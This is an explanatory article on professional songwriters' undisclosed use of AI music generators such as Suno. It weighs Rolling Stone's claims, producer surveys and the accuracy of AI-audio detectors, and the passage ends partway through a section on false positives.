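# Hidden AI use by hit songwriters and the question of disclosure in music

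## How is a hit song made, and where can an AI generator come in?

An AI music generator is an online service that turns a text description, lyrics or an uploaded recording into finished audio, usually with singing. The best known is Suno, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its users include hobbyists and professional songwriters and producers. In March 2026, Rolling Stone reported that established songwriters and producers use it in secret because they fear a backlash. Disclosure here means telling someone, such as a co-writer, a label, a streaming service or the public, that a generator was used to help make a song. How much there is to disclose depends on when the generator was used, and a commercial song goes through many stages before release.

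### From the writing session to the release

Those stages are easy to see in Nashville country music, where they are unusually separate. Two or three writers meet for a session and come away with words, a melody and chords. The song may exist only as a voice memo, a phone recording of somebody singing over a guitar. Writers aren't paid for the session. Some have a contract with a publisher, which places their songs with artists and collects their royalties in return for a share. These writers may be living on an advance, which the publisher later deducts from their royalties.

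To sell the song, the writers need a demo, a trial recording that gives an artist an idea of the finished song and is normally never heard by the public. Writers have usually hired a producer, known in local slang as a "track guy," to make it for $500 to $1,000 a song, according to *The future of country music is here, and it's AI*, Digitpatrox's repost of Charlie Harding's late-2025 article for The Verge. Fuller demos also use session musicians, who earn a set fee. Publishers used to pay for the band, but the Nashville guitarist Kenny Greenberg says that money is gone (Lefsetz, *Suno Demos*, 2026).

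The publisher then offers the demo to labels and managers, who may pass it to an artist. Most songs get no further than this. RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026), a first-person essay by a Nashville songwriter, describes a pitch night at which fifty writers each got ninety seconds of a publisher's attention. On such a night, the publisher's representative takes copies of perhaps half a dozen songs, only so that she may later listen to the rest of each one. Nobody earns anything at this stage. Rough singing and poor sound are normal, so a polished demo has an obvious appeal. The essayist noticed several Suno tracks that evening and thought most of them were better as recordings than as songs.

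An artist who wants the song "cuts" it, which means recording it from scratch with a producer, studio players and engineers. The label usually fronts the cost and recovers it from the artist's royalties. Players and engineers earn fees, and the producer commonly earns a fee plus a percentage of the recording's income. After mixing and mastering (the final adjustment of loudness and tone), a distributor delivers the file to the streaming services, along with metadata that includes the credits (the names of the writers, performers and producers).

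This process is slow. Jon Sherwood, who co-wrote the Bailey Zimmerman and Luke Combs hit "Backup Plan", told The Verge that the fastest he had seen a song go from writing session to country radio was two years. At that pace, if writers made a demo with an AI generator in late 2025, the song would reach the radio in late 2027.

Pop and hip-hop songs are often made differently. A producer may start with a beat, the artist writes over it, and parts of the first rough version are kept in the release. Re-recording is then optional, so an AI-generated part can end up in the final song.

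### Composition, recording, split and sample

A released song involves two copyrights, one in the composition (the words and music) and one in the sound recording (a particular performance of it). A cover is a new recording of the same composition. Writers and their publishers normally own the composition, while a label or a self-releasing artist owns the recording. Each stream earns money for both, but a songwriter who does not perform on the record depends on income from the composition.

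Co-writers agree on a split, the share of the song's copyright and income that each of them receives. Three writers with equal shares hold a third each; if they later credit a fourth person on equal terms, each share drops to a quarter. A track producer or guitarist who works for a flat fee normally holds no share, even if people remember the song for the riff he came up with. Musicians were negotiating the line between writing a song and arranging it well before AI generators existed.

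A sample is a piece of an existing recording that a producer uses in a new one. The producer needs permission, called clearance, from the owners of both the recording and the underlying composition. The owners can ask for a fee or a share of the new song, or they can refuse. If the producer hires musicians to replay the passage instead, only the composition's owners need to give permission.

### What a generator takes in and gives back

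A generator can work from just a few words. WBUR (2026) described Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, and a research scientist typing a genre, two instruments and a tempo to get a rhythm track. They then refined it with editing tools. Suno's simple mode returns two versions for each request, according to *Suno*, Tianshi's company profile for Contrary Research. The advanced mode also takes lyrics, audio clips and voice clips. It has one slider for how strange the result may be and another for how closely it should match the style description.

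For a professional songwriter, uploading audio probably matters more than writing a prompt. In September 2024 Suno introduced Covers, which *Introducing Covers* (Saadeddine, 2024) presented as a way to restyle anything from a voice memo to a finished track while keeping the melody. A writer can upload a composition and get back a performance of it. That performance can be in the writer's own voice since March 2026, when *Suno v5.5* (Shulman, 2026) announced a feature that generates vocals in a subscriber's voice after checking the uploaded singing against a random phrase the subscriber speaks. The same release let subscribers tune a version of the model on their own catalogue.

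Suno's current models date from September 2026. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) lists text, audio, images and video as possible inputs. Users can change one section of a song, or a single word of the lyric, without altering the rest. They can also pick out a riff, isolate the guitar and build a new beat around it. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, judged these to be tools for people who already make music, which seems right. Suno is retiring its older models, as it agreed to do when it settled a copyright suit with Warner Music in November 2025.

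The generator returns a complete track with a singer and a band. According to Suno's price page in April 2026, paid subscribers can also split a track into as many as twelve stems, the separate vocal and instrument tracks, so a producer can keep the generated drums and discard the generated singer. The songwriter in the RealClearBooks essay worked this way, uploading a rough demo and the lyrics and then generating many versions, one of which had a superb vocal but a drum sound that ruined the second verse. The songwriter combined two versions at home, muted the AI singer and sang over the generated band to make a hybrid track.

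Tianshi names two competitors to Suno: Eleven Music, from the audio company ElevenLabs, and Google's Lyria 3, which produces tracks of up to three minutes. Udio, once Suno's closest rival, settled with Universal Music in October 2025 and shifted from open-ended generation towards letting fans remix existing music.

Assistive AI, by contrast, processes audio that people have already made. It separates a mixed recording into stems, removes noise, or masters a finished mix, but it adds no new performance. Some products are both assistive and generative. Suno's production program, Studio 2.0, can split an outside recording into stems, and it can also generate a new part from a typed request or from MIDI, the note data that a keyboard sends to a computer (Phipps, 2026, *Introducing Studio 2.0*). A producer who says only "I used Suno on this" could therefore have used it to process a recording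 or to generate a new part.

### A demo in thirty seconds

In a session that The Verge reported, the generator did the job of the track guy. Patrick Irwin, a songwriter who had recently moved to Nashville, was writing with Sam Fink and Duane Deerweater. They had a voice memo of a song, "Hold On To You", with just guitar and vocals. One of Irwin's co-writers opened Suno, uploaded the memo and typed "traditional country, male vocal, folk country, story telling, 90s country, rhythmic". Thirty seconds later they had two produced demos with drums, electric guitars, bass and backing harmonies. Irwin was astonished and disturbed.

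The prompt names only some genres and a type of voice, leaving the arrangement, the playing and the sound to the software. The three writers wrote the words and the melody, so the composition was theirs, but the generator produced most of what a listener would hear on the demo. The Verge found that this division of labour is usual in Nashville, partly because writers consider Suno's own lyrics too clichéd to use.

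Demos made with AI are much cheaper. Maggie Reaves, a songwriter in the same article, writes about 200 songs a year and used to save up for demos of some of them at $500 each. Demos of all 200 would have cost $100,000. Her Suno subscription costs $96 a year, which matches the price of the Pro plan, $8 a month billed yearly.

Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) set a new limit on that plan, Pro, of 20 downloads a month from 3 September, and a limit of 60 on Premier, the more expensive plan. A song and all its stems count as one download, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. Twenty a month is 240 a year, so Reaves could still export one demo of every song she writes, for about fifty cents each. Writers who want more can export without a limit from Suno Studio on Premier, which costs $24 to $30 a month according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches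 Studio 2.0 with MIDI support, an AI chat bar*. With either plan, the money writers save is income that demo producers and players used to earn.

At least in 2025, the cheap AI demo was not as good as the expensive one. The Verge compared the sound to an over-compressed MP3 and found the voices grainy, and Reaves estimated that 70 percent of what she got was solid enough to play in the car. Suno has since replaced those models, and a demo only has to get the song across anyway. When Reaves had one day to write for a major artist, she put the song through Suno, and her publisher called the result perfect and said it was going straight to the artist.

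### Four kinds of use

Professionals can use a generator for more than demos. The four kinds of use below differ in what remains of the generator's contribution in the released song.

1. A demo that humans later re-record. The country singer Joe Nichols received a Suno demo of "Say La V", sent it back as too pop, kept humming it, and released his own version in July 2026, according to Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools*. No generated audio has to survive this process, though the arrangement may. Lefsetz tells of the country star Kenny Chesney playing a demo in the studio and asking for one instrument's sound exactly as it was. Greenberg, his guitarist, had to explain that the demo came from Suno and that the instrument did not exist. It was a blend of guitar and keyboard, and he could only get close to it. Some singers even receive demos in an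 artificial copy of their own voice, which Dustin Lynch's manager confirmed to The Verge in Lynch's case.

2. A generated "retro" sample inside a track. A producer asks for something in the manner of an old soul or funk record, cuts out a few seconds and builds a new track on them, much as an earlier producer would have done with vinyl. There is no existing record to clear. The music publisher Eric Olson gave The Verge that reason for getting samples from Suno, and added that he need not worry about somebody else having sampled the same part. The generated audio may last only a bar or two, but listeners do hear it, and a loop can run through the whole song.

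3. Generated vocals or instruments left in the release. Jack Tempchin, who wrote "Peaceful Easy Feeling", made his album *Magic Mirror* by singing into Suno, sometimes with a guitar, and releasing what came back. For one song his entire prompt was the word "swing". He told Lefsetz openly that AI performs the songs, and said that he does not use Suno to write them, so the compositions are human and the recordings generated. A single mandolin part or backing vocal, kept from a set of stems, belongs under this heading too.

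4. Help with lyrics or melody. Here the generator contributes to the composition. Jacob Durrett, a producer at the Nashville company Big Loud, puts in a half-finished guitar idea and gets back several melodies and full song ideas, and the songwriter Kalen Nash has turned diary entries into whole songs, both according to The Verge. The producer A.B. Eastwood accepts AI for finishing touches. He objected when a colleague wanted to run a half-written song through Suno to hear it as 1990s R&B, and he told Nashville Scene's *Making Room for Home Studios* that it "felt like cheating". The help can also be very small. One of the Suno versions in the RealClearBooks essay had a minor chord in the bridge that the songwriter had not thought of and liked better. If a band re-recorded that song with the new chord, the use would fall under both 1 and 4: the release would contain no generated audio, but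 the generator would have changed the composition.

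## What did Rolling Stone report, and how strong is its evidence?

The Nashville writers who described their Suno demos to The Verge did so under their own names. In March 2026, Rolling Stone made the broader claim that top producers and songwriters use AI generators on a massive scale but keep quiet about it in public. The findings below come from a summary of that report, *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"*, published by The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. The summary quotes four people by name, who offer different kinds of evidence. The songwriter Lauren Christy describes her own work, while Michelle Lewis, also a songwriter, passes on what colleagues tell her. The engineer Young Guru gives an estimate, and the producer David Baron states a belief.

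### The four witnesses

Christy, who has written for Avril Lavigne and Britney Spears, got a text message from a "big star" looking for new songs. She put her lyrics and chords into an AI generator and sent back a polished demo almost immediately, and the star wanted to record it. This is the best evidence in the report because Christy spoke under her own name about her own AI use, while her colleagues reportedly hide theirs. But it covers only one song, and The Decoder names neither the star nor the song, so nobody can trace the demo to a released song.

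The story also leaves out who wrote the melody, which lyrics and chords alone don't supply. If Christy sang a melody into the software, the generator only performed her song, as it did for Patrick Irwin and his co-writers in Nashville. If she didn't, the generator also composed the melody, and the star was asking to record a song that software had partly written.

Christy also remembers a singer who heard an AI demo and complained, "I hate this robot. She's singing it better than I am." The singer evidently knew the voice was AI-generated, so at least some people in the industry know about the generators, and their use is hidden mainly from the public.

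Lewis has written for Cher and Hilary Duff and co-founded the advocacy group Songwriters of North America. She says writers in Nashville and Los Angeles use tools like Suno to turn lyrics and chords into fully arranged demos. She says they privately call it "kind of awesome" because they can write alone, keep the whole copyright and pay no producer. This is hearsay, but Lewis is well placed to hear it, and a songwriters' advocate has no obvious reason to invent praise for Suno. Her account of Nashville also matches what The Verge had found there a few months earlier.

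Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime engineer, estimates that "more than half" of sample-based hip-hop now uses generated retro samples instead of licensed soul recordings from the 1960s and 70s or hired musicians. He presumably hears a lot of music before its release and knows the people who make it. But it is unclear whether he means released tracks, beats in circulation or what producers send him, and The Decoder mentions no count behind the figure. The Decoder's subheading also overstates his estimate by saying that more than half of these tracks are "AI-generated", which is a much bigger claim than that they contain a generated sample.

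In 2025 the producer Timbaland co-founded a company, Stage Zero, to launch an AI-generated artist called TaTa, and Young Guru publicly opposed the project, according to Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025). He is therefore not promoting the technology, though as an opponent he may have his own reasons for thinking that AI is everywhere.

Baron is convinced that AI-generated music has already reached the Billboard charts. That is literally true and publicly known. *AI generated country hit tops Billboard chart using tech built in Massachusetts* (2025) reports that an openly AI-generated country song topped a Billboard sales chart in November 2025. It would be news if an established act had charted with undisclosed AI-generated audio, but Baron names no such record, though he is convinced one exists.

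The closest case involving a named artist comes from outside the Rolling Stone report. The Australian producer Josh Fawaz released a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" that charted in Australia and the United Kingdom in 2026, and commentators suspected him of relying heavily on generative AI. He then posted a video of Suno turning what he called his terrible singing into a commercially polished vocal. The Music Network judged it the clearest public glimpse yet of his workflow. This is more than Baron supplies, but Fawaz was not one of the established hitmakers Rolling Stone was writing about, and he showed his method only after people had begun to ask about it.

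Rolling Stone also reported that the major labels have no software that reliably detects AI music. They rely on an "honor system", trusting whoever submits a recording to disclose any AI in it. The Decoder does not attribute this finding to any particular witness. The finding helps explain the "don't ask, don't tell" norm that the report describes, in which writers don't volunteer the information and labels don't ask for it. AI use can go unmentioned without anyone lying. For example, Kenny Chesney learned that a demo came from Suno only when he asked for one of its sounds.

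### "Everybody is on it"

Ozempic is a diabetes drug that many people take to lose weight and would rather not mention. The comparison in The Decoder's headline comes from an interview that Mikey Shulman, Suno's chief executive, gave The Guardian earlier in 2026, not from any of Rolling Stone's four witnesses. According to Simpson's *We're the Ozempic of the music industry*, Shulman had been arguing that most people do not enjoy most of the time they spend making music, and that they admit this more readily one-on-one. He then said somebody had described Suno to him as "the Ozempic of the music industry", because everybody uses it and "nobody wants to talk about it".

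The remark is therefore an unnamed person's quip, repeated by Shulman, Suno's chief executive. He has a commercial reason to repeat it, since a wary musician has less to fear from Suno if all his rivals already use it. The company had 2 million paying subscribers and more than $300 million in annual recurring revenue by April 2026, and investors had valued it at $2.45 billion, according to giacomo.mov (2026), *AI Music's Tipping Point Has Arrived in 2026*. That source is a post on an AI video company's blog that relays reporting by Billboard and The Hollywood Reporter. Shulman also told The Hollywood Reporter that he doesn't meet many producers and songwriters who aren't using Suno at least a little. He may be sincere, but he probably spends little time with people who want nothing to do with Suno.

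Headlines soon repeated the quip without naming Shulman. The Decoder's headline credits it to "insiders", though the article names only one, Shulman. In October 2026 The Irish Times ran an opinion column by Walshe, *AI music has become 'the Ozempic of the industry'* (2026), whose headline goes on to state as fact that "Everyone is on it". The newspaper's summary of the column says it is impossible to know who is using Suno, in which case nobody can know whether the headline is true.

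Harvey Mason Jr., the chief executive of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, does not run an AI company but has made a similar claim. On a panel at an academy event, he called AI "ubiquitous" in the production of pop, R&B and some kinds of hip-hop. He said that "every single one of them is using AI", referring to the producers and songwriters he has worked with and the studios he has been in.

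Mason is speaking from experience, so his statement is better evidence than Shulman's secondhand quip. But he did not specify what the AI was used for, which could be anything from removing hiss to generating the whole band. Wyner, an expert quoted in the article about the country hit, was similarly vague in saying that listeners can assume AI played "some role" in most new popular music of the preceding few months. That would be true even if most of the songs had only been mastered with AI.

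### Private admissions and a camp in Hollywood

Rick Beato, a producer with a popular YouTube channel about music, says professional songwriters have told him privately that they use AI tools. Neon Music reported on his video and described these songwriters as hitmakers with publishing deals. This is the same sort of evidence as Lewis's, from someone with different contacts. It is hard to tell how much it adds, because the sources are unnamed and some may have confided in both Beato and Lewis.

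Autumn Rowe, a songwriter with credits with Jon Batiste, Dua Lipa and Ava Max, tells a story much like Christy's. *The AI Music Vibe Shift Is Real in 2026* (giacomo.mov, 2026), again relaying The Hollywood Reporter, says she described many of her peers making Suno demos of their songs and placing those songs with recording artists. Rowe is experimenting with Suno to rework old demos that nobody recorded. She doesn't sound like a promoter, because she also worries about younger writers who turn to Suno before they have spent many hours learning to write. She does not name any of the songs either.

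The post that carries her account also shows how easily this subject attracts unsupported claims. The blogger opens it by accusing songwriters who signed "Say No To Suno" letters of using AI generators in private, but doesn't name any. The signatories of the "Say No To Suno" letter that the same blogger listed in the earlier post were organisations, such as the Music Artists Coalition and the Artist Rights Alliance.

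Billboard's report of a secret Suno songwriting camp, held at a Hollywood studio during Grammy week in 2026, is more concrete. Timbaland attended, as did Gino the Ghost, who has written for Sabrina Carpenter and the Chainsmokers, and Om'Mas Keith, a Grammy-winning producer who has worked with Frank Ocean and Jay-Z. According to giacomo.mov, the writers gave Suno lyrics and a description of the song they wanted, and within minutes they had tracks with intricate production and convincing lead vocals. One song went from a prompt and some lyrics to a master recording in half an hour.

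String players, a drummer and other musicians then recorded their own parts. By the end, people had played about 90 percent of the recording. Only the singing was still generated, and the team planned to re-record that too. The finished song would then have contained no generated audio, although Suno generated the first version of its production.

The account of the camp names participants and describes the process step by step, but this was not an ordinary working week. Suno itself puts on songwriting camps and runs a private VIP program, according to Billboard's summary of an interview with Shulman, which Radio X carried. Timbaland is also a strategic adviser to the company, as Strohm points out in *Suno bad for music bad for AI*. The camp is good evidence of what skilled musicians can do with a generator when its maker is the host. Gino the Ghost's own habits are better evidence of normal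 practice. He says he uses Suno "like a more intuitive Splice" (Splice is a library of ready-made samples), which sounds like routine use.

The articles also rest on fewer separate inquiries than their number suggests. Saving Country Music's *Billboard Must Address AI on the Charts NOW* notes that Penske Media owns both Billboard and Rolling Stone. That doesn't make either report wrong, and the reporters may have worked independently. The overlap in sources is more serious, because Shulman spoke to The Guardian, Billboard and The Hollywood Reporter. The Verge's article from Nashville is a better check on Rolling Stone, because its author found his own working songwriters and described, step by step, what some of them had done with a particular song.

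### Herstand's rebuttal, and what silence can prove

Ari Herstand, a Los Angeles musician who wrote a guide to the music business, calls Mason's claim "patently false" in *AI Music Is An Abomination*. He writes that the studio he was in the week before did not use AI, and that many songwriters, producers and artists he has spoken with recently, many of them Grammy winners, don't use it either.

His testimony is as direct as Mason's. One studio without AI is enough to refute the claim that AI is "everywhere", but not what Mason said about the people he works with. Both men may be right about their own colleagues, because musicians tend to work with people who share their tastes. Colleagues would also be less likely to admit using AI to a man who calls AI music an abomination.

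Part of the disagreement is over what "AI" means. Herstand takes Mason to be talking about generators, but he also writes that everyone uses plugins (add-ons to recording software) and that most plugins are built on AI technology. If Mason was counting assistive AI, they hardly disagree. Herstand accepts that some professionals use generators and denies only that everybody does. Without naming anyone, he describes producers who can't sing and have an AI voice perform the tune, or who ask Suno for a bass line instead of booking a bassist. He has no objection to AI in demos if the tools are ethically trained, a condition he thinks Suno fails.

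His best argument is to ask why, if AI generators are in every pop and R&B room, no songwriter, artist or producer is talking about it proudly unless Suno is paying them. He lists a dozen stars and invites them to speak.

Some people have spoken publicly about AI. Christy and Rowe described their own use, as did the songwriters in The Verge, and nothing in those accounts suggests that Suno paid them. Successful producers such as Alex Kline have discussed AI on the record with American Songwriter, in *From Studio to Stage*, although discussing it is not the same as admitting to using it. Saving Country Music's *No, AI Is Not "Just Like AutoTune"* is hostile to the technology but agrees with the rapper Tyga that many musicians are using it "unabashedly". In March 2026, the introduction to Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts* also noted that more musicians were openly saying they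 use it. But most of these people work behind the scenes, unlike the stars on Herstand's list.

The weight of the stars' silence depends on how likely a star who used a generator would be to say so. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that all twelve use one and that each decides independently whether to talk. If each had an even chance of speaking up, the probability that all twelve would stay silent is 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000, and their silence would nearly prove Herstand's point that they can't all be users. If each had only a one in ten chance of speaking up, that probability would be 0.9¹², or 28 percent, and their silence would be unremarkable. If only six of them were users, it would rise to 53 percent. Silence is therefore some evidence that not everybody uses generators, but very little evidence against the claim that many do.

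The lower chance of speaking seems closer to the truth. The singer Teddy Swims faced heavy criticism when he admitted using AI. MusicRadar's *Using AI could become a dirty little secret* reported an older survey by the studio company Pirate, in which 52 percent of music-makers said they wouldn't tell their listeners about using AI. Most of them presumably had less to lose than a star. Stars also watch what happens to each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and this makes it more likely that all of them keep quiet.

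Herstand himself says that if the claim is true, the stars say nothing because they are ashamed. This weakens his argument, because if shame would keep AI users quiet, the stars' silence can't show that they don't use AI.

Producers' silence is weak evidence that everyone uses AI. The Ozempic line makes the shortage of open users part of the claim, so a producer's silence seems to confirm that he uses it. But producers who have never opened Suno don't talk about using it either. Wyner suggests that producers keep quiet partly for fear of being "canceled" and partly because the AI often doesn't matter to the creative process. Few producers would think to announce which program cleaned up a vocal.

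A public refusal to use AI is better evidence that someone doesn't use it than silence is. The producer Jack Antonoff has mocked people who are excited about new ways to "fake making art", and Herstand concludes that he clearly doesn't use AI. This inference is reasonable, since Antonoff would look foolish if someone caught him using an AI generator, but it applies to only one producer.

Christy's story has a similar limit, though it points the other way. Together with the accounts of Rowe, Gino the Ghost and the Nashville writers, it shows beyond reasonable doubt that established professionals use generators. It doesn't show how many do, because a reporter who looks for users will find some whether one professional in ten uses a generator or nine in ten do. Young Guru's "more than half" is the only estimate from Rolling Stone's four witnesses. None of the four names a released song, so even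 a reader who believes Christy's whole account can't tell which record she means or whether the star ever made it.

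## How common is hidden AI use, and can it be detected?

Surveys and AI detectors cover far more people and songs than Rolling Stone's four witnesses could. Music technology companies have surveyed producers about their own use of AI. Companies that receive uploaded recordings have run them through detectors, which are programs that estimate from the audio alone whether a recording contains generated sound. Most of the people who answered the surveys or made the recordings have probably never had a hit.

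### What producers say they use

Sonarworks, a company known for software that corrects the sound of studio speakers and headphones, commissioned the survey closest to Rolling Stone's subject. The magazine Sound On Sound ran it, and almost 1,200 people answered. Over 70 percent were working professionals with more than ten years in production or engineering, according to Inglis in *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, the magazine's article on the results. Producers made up 43 percent of respondents and audio engineers 21 percent, but songwriters only 14 percent, or about 160 people. Sonarworks also sells an AI vocal product, so it would benefit if professionals seemed comfortable with AI. But only a fifth of respondents had positive feelings about the technology.

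About one in five used AI regularly, and around half used it occasionally or as an experiment. Most of this was assistive AI. Audio restoration, such as removing noise, was the most common use at 58 percent, followed by mixing assistants at 38 percent and mastering services at 34 percent. Composition tools were at 21 percent, but that category may include programs that only suggest chords, so the share who had generated finished audio with a tool like Suno was probably smaller.

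These figures partly settle the argument between Harvey Mason Jr. and Ari Herstand over whether every producer uses AI. Most of the professionals in this survey use AI if the term includes noise removal, but most say they don't use generators.

Only 6 percent of Sonarworks' respondents said they would prefer to deliberately conceal their use of AI, while 52 percent of music-makers in the older Pirate survey said they wouldn't tell their listeners. This may be partly because Sonarworks offered a middle option, "situational disclosure", which meant admitting to AI use if asked. A producer who never mentions using Suno and is never asked about it could honestly choose that option. He would be among Pirate's 52 percent but not Sonarworks' 6 percent, and he would fit Rolling Stone's "don't ask, don't tell" description.

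Two other companies published surveys in November 2025, with very different headline numbers. Tracklib (2025) asked 1,734 producers and found that 32 percent used AI, mainly to separate stems and to master. Only 6 percent used fully generative tools, such as those that make a song from a prompt. Rowland (2025) reported that 87 percent of more than 1,200 music makers surveyed by LANDR, a distributor, used AI. That figure covers AI anywhere in a musician's work, including promotion and contact with fans, so a singer who has a chatbot draft her press release presumably counts. Each result also suits the company that published it, since LANDR sells AI music tools and Tracklib sells samples of human-made music.

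Tracklib's 6 percent is the most relevant of these numbers because it measures the use of generators separately from everything else. But it is a year old and covers hobbyists as well as professionals. Neither Tracklib's nor Sonarworks' summary gives separate figures for hit songwriters.

Sonarworks had heard more about secrecy in an earlier, smaller study, based on interviews with more than 100 industry professionals and consumers. In *'You Are Somehow a Villain If You Use It'* (Bova, 2025), its chief executive, Helmuts Bems, said that people with commercial deadlines had mostly tried AI and found it helpful, but did not want to talk about it publicly. Several interviewees also told stories of artists who submitted AI-generated songs as their own to labels that couldn't tell, though these stories are secondhand and Bems gives no names. He described this silence eleven months before Rolling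 Stone did.

Respondents to the Sonarworks survey thought AI could imitate mainstream pop and electronic dance music far more easily than hip-hop, because a rapper's performance matters so much. Young Guru's estimate is consistent with their view, since the generated samples he describes play behind the rapper's vocals, where a producer in another genre might never notice them.

### What detectors count

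SubmitHub, a platform musicians use to send their songs to playlists and blogs, launched an AI detector called SH Labs in June 2026 and used it in July to analyse more than one million tracks. Houghton (2026), in *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Exposes Huge Disclosure Gap*, reported that 23.2 percent were fully AI-generated and another 15.3 percent were hybrid, for a total of 38.5 percent. Of the artists whose tracks the detector flagged, 31 percent had stated that they used no AI tools.

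The 31 percent refers only to artists whose tracks were flagged. If it applies evenly across those tracks, about 12 percent of all the tracks were flagged and had artists who denied using AI. Ultimate Classic Rock (2026) wrote that the research raised the question of whether nearly a third of creators were lying, which is too broad. The question also assumes that the detector was right about the flagged tracks.

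MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* presented the total as a share of all new music released worldwide. But the streaming service Deezer was receiving about 170,000 new tracks a day in April, or some five million a month, roughly five times SubmitHub's million.

That daily total follows from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, which reported that fully generated tracks made up 44 percent of Deezer's deliveries. SubmitHub found a share of fully generated music about half as large, so the answer depends heavily on whose uploads a company counts. Hit songwriters also differ from SubmitHub's users, because they have publishers and labels to promote their songs and little reason to pitch them to blogs.

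Deezer reports a rapid rise in fully AI-generated uploads. In the summer of 2025, it received nearly 30,000 such tracks a day, about 20 percent of uploads, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay*. The share had reached 39 percent by January 2026. In October, Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, put the number at nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

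Few people listen to fully AI-generated tracks. They account for 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically bots playing songs to collect royalties. At the 85 percent rate, real listeners would play these tracks only 1,500 to 4,500 times in every million streams on the service.

The share of uploads that are AI-generated reveals little about hits because every file counts once, however many people play it. One person with a generator can upload hundreds of tracks in the time a songwriter takes to finish one song. This is also why Tracklib could find so few producers using generators while Deezer finds so many generated tracks. Deezer's figures cover only fully generated tracks, so they would exclude a hit with one generated backing vocal.

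### How a detector works

The artefact detectors that Deezer's researchers have published respond to traces of the software that produced the sound, regardless of the song's quality or style. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) explain in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* that most generators first produce a compressed description of the music, then use a decoder to expand it into a full sound wave. The decoder repeats the same kind of calculation throughout the recording, which leaves faint, regular patterns called artefacts. These are hard to hear under the music but can appear as evenly spaced peaks when a program analyses the frequencies.

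To train a detector, the researchers needed human and artificial examples that differed only in these artefacts. If the human examples had been mostly classical and the artificial ones mostly pop, the program might have learned to recognise classical music instead. They took 25,000 tracks from the Free Music Archive, an open collection, and compressed and rebuilt each one in nine ways with the kinds of decoder that generators use. The rebuilt copies had the same melody, players and file quality as the originals. The detector told the copies from the originals with 99.8 percent accuracy. It also recognised 99.9 percent of the snippets from 50 tracks that the generator MusicGen had made from text prompts.

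The same paper shows why such scores can mislead. When the researchers trained a detector on one family of decoders and tested it on another, its success rate usually fell to almost zero. The detector seems to classify a recording as real whenever it finds none of the artefacts it was trained to find, so music from a new generator can go unnoticed until someone retrains the detector on that generator's output.

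Deezer's working tool has improved since then. Wendel says that it recognises music from the most prolific generators, including Suno and Udio, and that Deezer can add others if it has examples of their output. He says the tool has also become better at catching generators it was never trained on. Deezer told RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) that it filters out 99.9 percent of AI-made music. That figure doesn't measure how often the tool flags a human recording by mistake.

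SubmitHub combines two models, according to its *AI Song Checker*. One examines the frequencies for textures typical of generators, and the other follows the melody, harmony and rhythm over time. Together they classify a song as human, hybrid or AI. SubmitHub acknowledges that the models need retraining as generators improve and always lag somewhat. Its July figures also predate the current Suno models, which were released in September.

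Detection scores are also easy to misread. SubmitHub's *How do you decide a song is 85% AI?* explains that the percentage is a likelihood, so a score of 85 percent doesn't mean software made 85 percent of the song. Afchar and colleagues give the same warning about their detector. SubmitHub also combines fully generated and processed AI audio in one number, which makes it a poor guide to how much a human contributed.

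### Why hybrid tracks are harder

A professional is more likely to use a generated part in a human production than to release Suno's output unchanged. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026), Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at Deezer tested their detector on such hybrid tracks. They took 150 songs with separate vocal and accompaniment tracks, rebuilt one part with a decoder to imitate generated audio, and mixed it with the untouched other part. The detector made no mistakes on the fully human and fully rebuilt versions of these songs.

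The detector often classified songs that combined real and artificial parts as fully generated. With both parts at their original level, it did this for 55 percent of songs with artificial vocals over a real band and 99 percent of songs with a real singer over an artificial band. The researchers think the rate was higher with an artificial band because the detector relies on high frequencies, where drums and cymbals are strong, and because singers are silent for part of a song.

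A producer who puts a generated voice over real players has a good chance of avoiding detection. The Nashville songwriter who muted Suno's singer and sang over its band would almost certainly have the track labeled as AI-generated, vocals included. The detector would correctly find generated audio but overstate how much of the track was generated.

Separating the vocals from the band before testing them worked badly because the separation software spread the artefacts across both parts. The detector then classified about 95 percent of the real vocals in these songs as generated. Rigaud and colleagues did better by testing the full mix in short sections and comparing the results with how strong the voice and the band were in each section. If the artefacts fade whenever the singer stops, the voice is probably the generated part.

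Later work extends this to individual instruments. *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin, 2026) reports strong results for vocals, drums and guitar, but poor results for bass. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) tried to estimate the proportion of AI audio in a mix. A detector that was more than 99 percent accurate on tracks with either all AI audio or none gave scores that rose with the amount of AI audio, but too erratically to measure it. Vocals and bass were both hard to detect in that study, so the two papers' results conflict on vocals, the part that listeners notice most.

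These experiments are simulations. Rigaud and colleagues rebuilt human performances with a decoder instead of using new parts from Suno, and they left out mastering. They also worked with complete vocal or instrumental parts, so their results don't show how well a detector would handle a two-bar soul sample of the kind Young Guru describes.

No audio detector can find an AI demo that musicians have re-recorded. When Joe Nichols sang "Say La V" with his own band, the new recording did not carry over any artefacts from the Suno demo. The same is true when a writer takes a melody or a chord from a generator and plays it on a guitar. Rigaud and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases, since their definition of a hybrid covers only the recording. Lauren Christy and the Nashville writers described demos more clearly than any other use, so even a perfect detector could scan every song on the charts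 and miss the practice at the centre of Rolling Stone's report.

### How many denials could be honest?

SubmitHub's 31 percent may not be an accurate measure of dishonesty, because some of those artists may have told the truth. How many did depends on the detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-made tracks that it wrongly flags.

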